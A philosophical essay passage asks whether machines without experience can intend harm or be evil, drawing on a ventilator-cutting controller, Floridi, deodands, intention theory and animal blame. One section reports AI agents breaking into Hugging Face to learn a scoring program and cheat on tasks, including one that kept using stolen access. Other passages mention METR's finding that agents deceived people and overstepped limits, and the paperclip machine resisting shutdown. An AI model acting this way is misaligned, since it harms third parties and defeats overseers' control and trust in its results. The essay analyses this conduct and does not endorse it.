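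These comparisons have different implications. Parents stop answering for their children once the children can answer for themselves. A dog never reaches that stage, and its owner may be to blame every time it bites someone. If an autonomous machine is like a pet, as Floridi and Sanders say, its makers or owners do not lose their responsibility the way parents do. Floridi and Sanders also point out that someone who gives you a coin is not responsible for the decisions you make by tossing it, but whoever let a coin toss control the ventilators would be responsible for doing so.

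Aslantatar (2025), in *A new problem of evil?*, takes up the same question for AI. The harm AI causes might be moral evil, because people designed the system, or it might resemble natural evil, because nobody intended the harm. He presents artificial evil as a category with elements of both, and says it is still evil because the suffering is real. The free will defence holds that God could be justified in permitting evil for the sake of creatures with free will, and he suggests that the autonomy of AI could perhaps be justified in the same way.

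In the free will defence, free creatures are to blame for the evil they choose, which helps clear God. The parallel with machines fails here because a machine that merely regulates itself cannot take over the blame from its makers. They would have to defend its autonomy by showing that the benefits were worth the risks, as they would with any other dangerous product.

"Artificial evil" may still be a useful label for harm that comes from a machine working as designed, because it directs attention to the design rather than to a broken part or a villain. But the label classifies harm by its source, and a machine can be the source of great harm without being evil in the narrow sense.

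### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". Floridi (2013) restates the argument in *The Ethics of Information* and answers objections to it.

Whether something is an agent depends, in their view, on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that an observer takes into account. If we describe a woman called Alice only as something that affects her environment, she is no different from an earthquake. They therefore choose a level that includes three further properties:

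- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without this being a direct response to interaction.
- **Adaptability:** its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A system that has all three at the chosen level is an agent. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

Floridi illustrates this with two agents in a hospital, H and W, which an observer watches through a video camera. Both monitor patients, make flexible decisions and learn from past treatments. H kills a patient and W cures her. One is human and the other artificial, but the video does not reveal which. He concludes if you cannot tell them apart, you should count both as moral agents.

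The electricity controller in version B meets part of this test. It is interactive because it responds to prices and loads by switching circuits on and off. It is autonomous if it also changes state between readings, for instance by updating a forecast on a timer. As described so far, it is not adaptable, because it always applies the same rule. It would become adaptable if it compared each month's bill with its forecasts and revised how it chooses which circuits to cut. A hospital manager who could see the prices, commands and bills, but not the code, would then observe all three properties. The controller's actions can also kill people, so it would be a moral agent by this test, even though it has no information about patients.

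Versions C and D would pass with the same addition and for the same reasons. Version C's representation of the deaths and version D's ability to explain why causing them is wrong do not affect the result. The software in version A might also pass, but it did not cut off the ventilators.

Floridi and Sanders also propose judging such agents against a threshold for acceptable behaviour, which people set. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. If the hospital allowed no loss of power to occupied ventilators, one night's violation would be enough to make the controller evil. In Floridi's own, much milder examples, an email filter does something morally bad when it blocks a message it should have let through, and a noughts-and-crosses program behaves unethically if it loses after having enough time to learn, because its opponent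 may come away with a false idea of their own skill. Few people would call either program evil in the narrow sense.

Floridi does not claim that these programs are to blame. He distinguishes between being accountable for an action and being responsible for it. An agent is accountable if it is the source of something morally good or evil, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and killed him anyway, so he is accountable for the death but not responsible. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be accountable too, but Floridi says it would be responsible, and so open to blame, only if it also had "a mental and intentional life".

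Accountability in this sense is little more than causal responsibility, restricted to things that count as agents. The theory therefore gives only limited support for calling a machine evil. It holds that moral agency does not require intention or moral understanding, but evil in the narrow sense requires moral responsibility, and Floridi agrees that responsibility requires intentional states.

### Objections to mindless morality

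Storms and rivers also cause harm, and nobody calls them moral agents. Floridi himself says that re-engineering a harmful machine no more punishes it than building higher banks punishes a river. His criteria do separate the two cases, because a river cannot change the rules by which it behaves. But it is unclear why adaptability should turn a cause of harm into a moral agent. Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics respond to their environment, change state by themselves and alter how they respond over time, and they kill many people. Floridi might even accept these bacteria as moral agents. He already accepts search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents, although he thinks a rescue is only a game to the dog.

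Others object that the choice of level is arbitrary. Floridi discusses Menace, a 1961 system that learns to play noughts and crosses with matchboxes and beads. It has 304 boxes, one for each position in which it might have to move, and the beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator chooses each move by picking a bead at random. When Menace loses, the operator removes one bead for each move it made. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them, so that in time Menace stops losing.

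Someone who watches a single game will see that Menace is interactive and autonomous, but not that it is adaptable. Over a whole tournament, they will also see it improve, so it qualifies as an agent. Someone who also looks inside the boxes will see a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. Nothing changes the rules at that level, so Menace does not qualify as an agent.

Floridi replies that people need a good reason for the level they choose. He thinks the right level for studying moral agency must be one at which human beings qualify as moral agents. He also thinks a level that hides the code is appropriate for commercial software, since its users cannot read the code anyway. But then the makers of the controller could end its moral agency by publishing the code, without changing anything it does. A complete enough account of Alice's brain might end her moral agency too. Floridi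 doubts that mathematics could capture everything relevant about a human being, but whether Alice is a moral agent should not depend on how far neuroscience gets.

Johnson objects to the choice of level for another reason. She thinks a level that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it is irrelevant to whether the machine is a moral agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels as Floridi and Sanders to identify differences between human moral agents and computers. It also discusses whether the designer of a program that rewrites itself could ever stop being responsible for what the program does.

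The hospital video has a similar weakness. Someone watching it may be unable to tell whether the doctor is a human or a machine, but may also be unable to tell whether a death was murder or an honest mistake. Floridi complains that appealing to intentions assumes privileged access to an agent's mind, but courts infer intentions without such access, using messages, answers to questions and evidence of what the defendant knew. Comparable evidence would distinguish version B, which has no data about patients, from version D, which can say why patients should not die.

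Floridi thinks the only strong objection is that nothing is a moral agent unless it could in principle go on trial for what it does. He replies that moral evaluation is not only about responsibility, since parents evaluate what small children do long before the children are responsible for it. Brey finds this way of separating agency from responsibility unsatisfactory because philosophers have traditionally tied the two so closely. He suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that can reason about morality but is not responsible.

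This is largely a dispute about words, but Brey's term is less misleading. Most people who hear that a machine is an evil moral agent will assume that it is to blame, which Floridi denies. Floridi uses the term because he wants people to be able to deal with a harmful program even when there is no individual to hold accountable, as may happen when teams build software using components from many sources. But engineers can repair or delete the program without calling it a moral agent. If the label persuaded people to stop looking for a responsible person, it could also protect careless makers.

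### Putting objects on trial

People took action against harmful objects long before anyone had a theory of artificial agents. Until 1846, if an object caused someone's death, English law made its owner forfeit it, or its value, to the Crown, whether or not the owner had done anything wrong. The object was called a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought the practice began as an expiation for the souls of people who had died suddenly. Under the rules he described, what the owner forfeited depended on what had physically contributed to the death. If a man died in a fall while climbing on the wheel of a stationary cart, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If a moving cart ran him over, the owner lost the whole cart and its load, because their weight had made the injury worse.

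When the railways arrived, deodands became a way to penalise companies. In 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip at Sonning, in Berkshire, and several passengers died. A coroner's jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and its trucks. The jurors are very unlikely to have thought the engine deserved punishment. The money was not meant for the bereaved families. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and passed a separate law that allowed families to sue for compensation.

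In Book IX of the *Laws*, Plato proposes a trial for any lifeless thing that kills a person. The victim's nearest relative should appoint the closest neighbour as judge, and should cast the guilty object beyond the country's borders. Lightning and other bolts from the gods are exempt. He prescribes much the same for an animal that kills, except that the animal is put to death first. The trial is meant to purify the relative and the rest of the family, since the Greeks believed that a killing brought pollution. It does not matter whether the object fell on the victim or the victim fell on the object, so the judge is not looking for anything like a motive.

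Either practice would have treated all four versions of the controller alike, because a coroner's jury, or Plato's neighbour, would have needed to establish only that the controller caused the deaths. It would not have mattered whether it had a worn contact or could explain why killing the patients was wrong.

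## Whether a machine without experience can intend harm

If premise (4) is right, a machine without experience never intends anything, so we only have to establish what it caused. A jury that set a deodand likewise had to decide only what had caused the death, whereas a jury in a murder trial must also decide what the defendant intended, because a shove can be accidental or deliberate.

On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Someone who flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will provide it does so intentionally. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like one that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) takes from the philosophical literature. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the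 car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's plan caused the death, but only by making him nervous, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets out three senses of "intention" that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished: an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. A machine might be capable of one without the others.

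### Beliefs and desires without feeling

Semler argues that beliefs, desires and intentions can all exist without experience. In her example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but there is nothing it is like to hold it. Feeling is not part of the main theories of belief either. On representational theories, a believer has an internal representation of what she believes. On functional theories, a belief is a state with the right causal connections to perception, behaviour and other mental states. Interpretationist theories require only that the believer behaves in the appropriate patterns.

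These theories have different implications for the hospital controller. Version C contains a number for the expected deaths and version B does not, so on a representational theory only version C could believe that six people will die. But the two versions always make the same choices, and an interpreter who saw only those choices would have no reason to credit them with different beliefs. On a functional theory, their beliefs can differ, because the number in version C would affect its behaviour if an engineer raised the price of a death above $7. People also have many beliefs that don't affect what they do, because they don't care about the subject.

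Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, counts any system as intentional if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from what he calls the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating the system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks this view makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of an intentional explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, and he wants the explanation to be clearly better than its rivals. We can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, but a mechanical description works just as well. The same goes for versions B and C, since one line of arithmetic predicts everything they do. It would be much harder to predict what version D will say about a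 new case without mentioning what it takes to be true.

Desire is a harder case for Semler, because wanting something often involves a feeling. She favours the popular Humean account, on which a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. On pleasure-based theories, desiring something instead involves enjoying its satisfaction or looking forward to it. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must be distinct, because a cause is distinct from its effect.

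The difference between desire and pleasure does not show that a being incapable of pleasure can have desires. A desire could be a disposition to feel pleasure, and a being that cannot feel pleasure would lack that disposition, just as an object that cannot break is not fragile. A better objection to these theories is that people can want things without expecting or getting pleasure from them. A severely depressed mother may still want her children fed, even if she neither expects nor gets any pleasure from feeding them.

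Semler also describes Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. This desire has no particular feel, and neither does her underlying desire to share her knowledge. Semler allows that the chain of desires might end in a feeling of fulfilment, but doubts that this feeling is part of what it is for Thea to want the marker.

Kaitlyn and Thea both have experiences, however, so their cases show only that a particular belief or desire can occur without being felt. To show that a being that had never felt anything could have beliefs or desires at all, Semler needs the theories, in particular the claim that a state's role is enough to make it a belief or a desire.

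### Intentions as plans

Michael Bratman also describes intention by the roles it plays. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that an intention, for Bratman, is a commitment to a course of action and not just a strong desire. Someone who intends to fly to Zurich on Friday stops weighing up other trips and turns down invitations for that evening. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that people who intend to do something have to work out how to do it, and that they keep track of whether they are succeeding. Semler takes all this to be reasoning about means and ends, which need not feel like anything.

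Version C does not meet these conditions. It scores its options, picks one and starts again, so its choice one night does not commit it to anything the next day. Engineers could change that by having it schedule cuts in advance, refuse maintenance work that clashed with the schedule, and check afterwards whether it had saved money. These additions would not have to give it experience.

Some existing systems already make plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which are language models built into larger programs that allow long-term planning. The characters in Smallville, a simulated town, choose what to do by recording observations, reflecting on them and making plans. *Meta-ethics and AI* denies that present language models have moral intentionality, because the principles they follow come from their developers. But a soldier who carries out somebody else's plan still intends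 what he does.

### Borrowed meaning

John Searle thought that no amount of organisation of this kind was enough. His objection concerns what philosophers call "intentionality", the property of being about something, which beliefs and hopes have as well as intentions. The word "Paris" on a map has a borrowed meaning, because it is about the city only through people's use of it, while a traveller's thought about Paris has an original meaning that doesn't depend on anyone else's use. Searle thought that the symbols in a computer had only borrowed meaning, like the word on the map.

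In his best-known argument, John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese characters to one another. By following the rules, the man writes answers that a native speaker would accept, but he does not understand them. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

If the number for deaths in version C stands for deaths because an engineer labelled it that way, its meaning may well be only borrowed. But if a controller learned from unlabelled hospital records to track a quantity that rises when patients are in danger, no engineer would have decided what that quantity stood for.

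Some philosophers think a connection of this sort can give a machine's words meaning. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Grindrod argues for this from Ruth Millikan's theory that words are about the world when they do their job by corresponding to it. The paper argues that even if Grindrod is right, this does not show that a model has mental states, and it finds no strong evidence that present systems have genuine intentionality. This is a fair objection to inferring intentions from fluent text, but it does not rule out intentions in a machine without experience.

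Searle made an argument that would rule out intention in a machine without experience. He held that a state is mental only if it could, in principle, become conscious. His reason was that people always think of a thing under some aspect. Louis can want to kill "my uncle" without wanting to kill "that pedestrian", even though they are the same man. Searle thought that only a state's link to a possible conscious thought could determine its aspect, and that facts about behaviour or wiring could not. If he is right, premise (4) is true of intention, and no version of the controller intends anything.

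But the two aspects do affect what Louis would do. If somebody told him that the man crossing the road was his uncle, he might stop trying to avoid hitting the man. A machine could keep separate records for "uncle" and "pedestrian" and merge them when it learned that both referred to one person. Searle could answer that some rival interpretation would always fit the same facts. That may be true, but he would still have to explain how adding an experience rules out the rival. Philosophers still disagree about this, so premise (4) depends on a disputed theory of mind, even if it sounds like common sense.

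Himma claims more broadly that every capacity necessary for moral agency presupposes consciousness. According to Semler, these capacities include deliberation. If "deliberation" means consciously weighing reasons, it requires consciousness by definition, but then acting intentionally does not require deliberation. Himma says that dogs act and are intentional beings, although they cannot deliberate on reasons. If "deliberation" means comparing considerations and choosing differently when they change, it is not obvious why the comparison would have to feel like anything. One of Himma's reasons for the claim is that praise and punishment make sense only for beings capable of pride and shame. That may be true, but it concerns how we respond to an agent, not whether the agent intended anything.

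### Aiming at harm and accepting it

Even if Searle is wrong and a machine without experience can have intentions, Version C might not have intended the deaths, because it selected a dead circuit to save money.

Ward and colleagues propose a test for cases like this. An agent intends an outcome if it would find another action just as good once that action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not bother with the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

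Version C scores leaving the ventilators on at 42 and cutting their power at 0, and it picks the lower score. If leaving them on were also guaranteed to save the $42, both options would score 0 and it would have no reason to cut the power, so it intends the saving. If the patients were going to die whatever it did, leaving the ventilators on would still score 42 and it would still cut the power. By this test, Version C does not aim at the deaths, though it does foresee them, which Version B cannot do.

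The result would be different if the $42 went on the patients' monitors and a safety lock kept the monitors running for as long as anyone on the ward was alive. The controller would still give deaths no weight, but it would cut off the ventilators so that the monitors would switch off. If the patients were going to die anyway, it could leave the ventilators alone and save the same money. By the test, the controller in this version intends to kill the patients as a means of saving electricity, although nothing in its formula favours death for its own sake.

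*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that courts can treat a side effect as intended if it was extremely likely to follow from what the person was trying to do. Jeremy Bentham called this oblique intention. Version C would obliquely intend the six deaths, but Version B would not, because an agent cannot directly or obliquely intend a result it did not foresee.

### Harm without hatred

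Many warnings about advanced AI concern a machine that would kill people, though not for its own satisfaction. They often rely on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can help an agent work out how to get what it wants but doesn't determine what it wants.

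Nick Bostrom's standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were powerful enough, it would harm people without having to hate them. It would stop them from switching it off, since it couldn't make paperclips while off, and it would use up the land and materials they need to live, and eventually the people themselves.

Some moral philosophers would object that nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. If they are right, a machine that understood morality could not be completely unmoved by it. The thesis could still be true, because a machine might plan brilliantly without ever acquiring moral understanding. It is also only a claim about what is possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that AI agents routinely deceived people or overstepped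 their limits to finish hard tasks. METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

The paperclip machine would intend some of the harm it did. If it killed the people who were about to switch it off, their deaths would be a means to its goal, much as resisting shutdown is a means for the coffee-making robot in Ward and colleagues' example. But deaths from starvation would be a side effect if the machine covered farmland with factories.

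An agent can accept a harmful side effect without ill will. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. The surgeon foresees the likely death as clearly as version C foresees the six deaths at the hospital. It operates because the patient's survival counts in its decision, whereas version C gives no weight to the survival of the six.

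That sort of indifference would be a serious fault in a person. A man who steps over an injured stranger has noticed the stranger and disregarded him, and people can reasonably resent this even if he wished the stranger no harm. Version B is indifferent only as a rock is, because it does not register the deaths. Version C does register them, so it is closer to the man. However, the man could have seen the stranger's injuries as a reason to stop, while version C cannot assess whether the zero in its formula is right. An engineer who knowingly put the zero there would be a better example of ill will than the controller. Indifference can therefore count as ill intent without malice, provided the agent could have recognised the harm as a reason against acting.

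### Free will and control

An agent that intends harm may still have an excuse if it could not have done anything else. Johnson went further and denied that computers could have intentions at all, because intentions arise from an agent's freedom. List thinks that computers could be free. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent that pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
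2. It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
3. Its intentional states control what it does, so that it would not have acted as it did without them.

List argues that a machine running deterministic code can still meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one next step, but a description of the system's beliefs and goals leaves out most of that detail and can be compatible with several different actions. A critic could say that this just reflects our ignorance, and that a tossed coin has "alternatives" in the same sense. List would answer that a coin does not meet the other two conditions. If the criticism works, it also threatens human free will, assuming brains are deterministic.

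By this standard version C is probably not free, because it works in much the same way as a simple chess program, which evaluates every legal move and plays the one with the best score. List would not attribute free will to such a program, because we can explain its play equally well without mentioning choice.

List says that free will does not require consciousness, and that a philosophical zombie could have it. But he calls his definitions deliberately thin, and accepts that free will and consciousness would be linked if intentional agency required consciousness. He shows that free will need not add a requirement for experience beyond whatever intention requires, so his argument does not independently refute Searle.

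The philosopher Frank Martela applies the same three conditions to existing technology. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two examples: Voyager, an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela concludes that both have "functional free will", because we have to assume it to understand and predict what they do. List, who leaves open whether any current system has free will, dislikes the word "functional" because it suggests an inferior kind of free will.

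Martela also says that moral responsibility may move from developers to the AI agents themselves, though he agrees that free will alone would not make the agents responsible. List thinks great apes have free will too but largely lack the capacity for moral thought, which moral responsibility requires.

### The "motives" behind the Hugging Face attack

These accounts also help assess claims about why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Decoder reported that OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and that they were looking for a way to trick the program that would score them. They seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how that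 program worked.

METR had AI systems analyse the reasoning that 100 of the agents wrote down as they joined the attack. The systems classified 97 agents as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. Interest in the scoring program was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and interest in solutions or other attempts for about 30%. METR's staff did not have time to check these classifications closely. METR also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

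An interpretationist who says that the agents had this motive means that attributing it to them makes sense of what they did and helps predict what they would do next. For example, an agent that joined the attack to cheat on its task should lose interest once the attack no longer looks useful for cheating. One agent, which had organised much of the earlier research into cheating, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had been told to break into, so that it could swap in easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no such connection, although METR notes that it may instead have run out of budget.

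A functionalist claims that some state inside the agents caused the attack and would have led them elsewhere if they had thought the information was elsewhere. The agents' written reasoning is good evidence for such a state, but people sometimes give reasons that did not cause their actions, and models may do so too. A representational theory also requires that something in the agents represented their goal.

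The agents did well by Bratman's standard. They divided up the work, tracked progress and held one another to commitments. One had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances, tried to put it off, and then apparently decided to keep its word. Searle would say the agents only acted *as if* they had motives. On a pleasure-based theory of desire, a motive requires feelings, and METR's findings do not establish that the agents had any. Many agents wrote excitedly when they discovered one another, but an agent without experience could write the same words.

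If the agents had intentions, they probably intended the break-in. For most of them it was a means of getting information, and they would have had little reason to break in if they could have got it another way. There is no sign that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face. As with Alice's car, any harm to the company looks more like a side effect that did not deter them.

Not all the agents were as indifferent as version C. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another, because of the ethical risk, would not shut down or delete the company's machines, but kept using its stolen access. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. This is closer to a controller that prices a death at $5, which gives the harm some weight but not enough to stop it from acting.

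## Why wolves and mosquitoes are not blamed

On almost any theory of intention, a wolf that chases a deer intends to kill it. The wolf picks out a weak animal, follows it when it turns, and stops once it is dead. The wolf very probably has experiences too. Nobody blames it, even though it has both intentions and experiences, which people say machines lack. The mosquito, often mentioned alongside the wolf, is a different test case because it may not feel anything and does not aim at anybody's death.

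The wolves that people call evil are mostly in stories. In *Beast and Man* (1978), the philosopher Mary Midgley complained that people picture the wolf as it looks to a shepherd while it is carrying off a lamb. She compared this to judging the shepherd by how he looks to the lamb when he decides to slaughter it. She thought people had avoided admitting how savage humans can be by projecting that savagery onto animals. Real wolves, she wrote, are faithful to their mates and very rarely kill anything they do not need to eat.

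The wolf in *Little Red Riding Hood* finds out where the grandmother lives, lies to the girl and puts on a disguise. Because the storyteller has given it a human mind, it seems reasonable to call it evil. A real wolf also kills to eat, but it lacks human understanding.

### What a mosquito might feel

Mosquitoes contribute to far more human deaths than wolves do. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed 634,000 people in 2025, about 464,000 of them children under five (*World malaria report 2026*, as reported by allAfrica, 2026). A female *Anopheles* mosquito drinks blood because she needs the protein for her eggs. If she has bitten an infected person, she may later pass the malaria parasite to someone else through her saliva. She knows nothing about the parasite or the illness, just as version B of the hospital controller switched off the ventilators without representing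 any patients.

Scientists disagree about whether insects have experiences. Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, argued that insects do. Their argument builds on neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that the basis of consciousness is in the midbrain, an evolutionarily old region beneath the cortex. The midbrain combines information from the senses into a model of the animal moving through its surroundings. Barron and Klein argued that this is enough for experience, and that the insect brain's central complex does the same thing.

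The argument depends on Merker's theory, and *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) finds the human evidence for that theory weak. Merker relied heavily on children born without most of their cortex, who still turned towards things and seemed to recognise their families. But these children usually have some cortex left, and they cannot report what they experience. Blindsight is another problem for the theory. After damage to their visual cortex, people with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, though they can guess what is there better than chance. Their midbrain is intact, so an intact midbrain does not seem to be enough for conscious sight.

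Other researchers look for behaviour that suggests feeling. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which bumblebees learned that a blue target offered sugar water and a green one did not. The bees hesitated when shown a turquoise target, but those that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar flew to it sooner, as if they were more optimistic. Chittka and colleagues do not treat this as proof of feeling. They also report that headless cockroaches can learn to stop trying to escape a repeated unpleasant stimulus, which looks like despair but probably is not.

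Pain is especially hard to establish because an animal can detect damage and pull away without feeling anything. Biologists call this nociception. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, a recent study of ants, distinguishes it from pain, which has to be felt. In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) applied eight criteria for sentience to six orders of insects. They concluded that adult flies and mosquitoes, which belong to the same order, satisfy six of the eight, which they rated as strong evidence for pain. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) had argued in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that the fruit fly lacks the circuits needed to feel pain, which they think requires a brain to predict and keep track of its own processing. They add that their model may be deficient and that they have not proved that insects feel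 nothing.

A group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in April 2024, and hundreds of researchers have signed it. It makes a weaker claim than either side, that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects (quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2024). Klein and Barron (2025) believe that insects have experiences, but even they think, in *Phenomenal interface theory*, that a list of behavioural signs will always seem unsatisfying without a theory of how and why insects came to have experiences.

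Mosquitoes are not to blame for malaria, whether or not they are conscious. If researchers proved that mosquitoes feel hunger and pain, people might hesitate before swatting one, but they would not start to blame mosquitoes for the disease. Proof that mosquitoes feel nothing would make no difference to blame either.

### Need and choice

A wolf pack that kills more than it needs does not seem any guiltier than one that kills a single elk and eats it, even though people often excuse wolves by saying that they have to eat. In March 2016 a pack killed 19 elk in one night near Bondurant, Wyoming, and ate very little of them. Biologists call this surplus killing. Hans Kruuk, a zoologist who studied it in several predators, suggested that a full stomach stops a carnivore from looking for prey but not from killing prey within easy reach. Wolves may also return to a carcass later if people leave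 it alone, but 19 elk is still more than a pack needs for one night.

Chimpanzees are a harder case, because some of their killing has little to do with food. In the 1970s, at Gombe in Tanzania, males from one community attacked and killed the males of a smaller community that had split off from it. They typically caught a victim alone, held him down and beat and bit him. A 2014 study by Michael Wilson and colleagues collected 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim by about eight to one. Such killings may win a community territory and food in the long run, but we do not excuse human armies for killing to win land.

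Need does not reliably excuse people either. In 1884 two English sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, starving in a lifeboat, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, and ate him. A court convicted them of murder, although the Crown reduced their death sentence to six months in prison. Their need was at least as urgent as a wolf's, and it made people more lenient, but the court still expected them to understand that hunger did not entitle them to kill him.

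If need alone explained why we don't blame wolves and mosquitoes, that explanation would not excuse the machine. The hospital controller does not have to eat, and nothing would have happened to it if it had spent the $42.

Another excuse is that the animal could not have done anything else. If this means that a wolf has no alternatives, it is hard to believe, because wolves abandon many chases, prefer some prey to others, and learn to avoid places where people shoot at them. According to List, great apes have free will. If the excuse means instead that the animal's brain and circumstances determined what it did, it may apply to humans as well.

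A better version of this excuse is that wolves, as far as anyone can tell, do not respond to moral reasons. A wolf can leave a lamb alone because the shepherd has a gun, but not because killing the lamb would be wrong. Philosophers call the ability to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ "reasons-responsiveness". Wolves have some of this ability, since they respond to danger and to the effort of a long chase.

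### Understanding and answering for it

The wolf's best excuse is that it has no concept of wrong. Unlike need, this excuses the pack in Wyoming as fully as a starving wolf. The sailors did have a concept of wrong, so they did not have the same excuse. The mosquito probably does, although her ignorance of the parasite would be enough by itself. A person who unknowingly passes on an infection, with no reason to suspect it, is not to blame for the illness.

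It is less clear that chimpanzees have this excuse. McGinn, who defines evil as the intentional destruction of the good, allows that some primates may have the kind of intention this requires. He also suggests that humans may have become capable of evil by acquiring the concept of the good. If chimpanzees have even a rough version of that concept, the attackers at Gombe may have had less of an excuse than wolves do. But their gang attacks are not evidence that they have it, because a raid requires cooperation and the ability to judge the odds, not a moral concept.

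Some people say instead that animals are blameless because they cannot answer to criticism. The guilty look of a dog that has stolen food, which many owners would cite against this view, seems to be a response to scolding and not to the theft. In a 2009 study, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz had owners forbid their dogs a treat and leave the room, then sometimes misled the owners about whether the dog had eaten it. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat.

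Blame depends on whether someone could have understood the criticism when he acted, and so on his grasp of right and wrong. Being unable to answer later is not in itself an excuse. A murderer who falls into a coma after the killing is still to blame for it, even though he can no longer respond to anyone.

### Rowlands on moral subjects

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks this account underestimates animals. Most philosophers distinguish only between moral patients and moral agents. Rowlands adds moral subjects, which a review of his book, *Can Animals be Moral?* (2014), defines as beings that act for moral reasons. A dog that comforts an injured companion out of sympathy would be a moral subject. According to *Animal Morality*, Rowlands thinks some animals may act from sympathy, kindness and patience, but also from anger, malice and spite. He does not think they are moral agents, because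 they probably cannot examine their motives and ask whether they ought to act on them.

If Rowlands is right, an animal could feel malice, act on it, and still not be evil in the narrow sense. Such an animal would be a stronger example than the wolf, because the wolf has no ill will toward the deer.

*Letting Animals Off the Hook* presents Rowlands with a dilemma. If an animal acts for moral reasons, it is unclear why it should not be responsible for the act. He can try to distinguish its reasons from those of a responsible agent, but the finer the distinctions become, the less it may mean to say that the animal acts for moral reasons. In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring argues that Rowlands's moral subjects only respond to moral reasons and do not act for them, since acting for a reason requires keeping track of it as a reason. She also thinks he sets the standard for responsibility too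 high, because responsibility does not depend on reflecting fully on one's own motives, which is an ideal that some humans can aim for.

Ring's second objection has some force, because adults often act without examining their motives and are still to blame. But most of them could have examined their motives, and Rowlands doubts that animals can. Similarly, a two-year-old may bite her brother out of spite, and her parents can see the spite without holding her responsible as they would an adult. So a being can seemingly act from a bad motive without being to blame, even if it is hard to say exactly when a growing child becomes responsible.

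*The Mental Homologies of Mammals* goes further and treats mammals as moral agents. It argues that they learn the rules of their social groups, such as not killing a companion who has submitted, and can choose whether to follow them, so people can hold them responsible much as they do children. But an animal can learn a rule without understanding why breaking it is wrong. Even on this view, a wolf that kills a deer is innocent, because the deer is not in the pack and no wolf has learned a rule against eating deer.

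### Pigs and weevils in court

European courts did sometimes put animals on trial. In 1457, at Savigny in Burgundy, a court tried a sow for killing a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin, and sentenced her to hang by her hind legs from a tree. Her six piglets had blood on them, but the court had no proof that they had taken part. It offered to return them to their owner if he would guarantee their good behaviour. He refused, so the court gave them to the local noblewoman.

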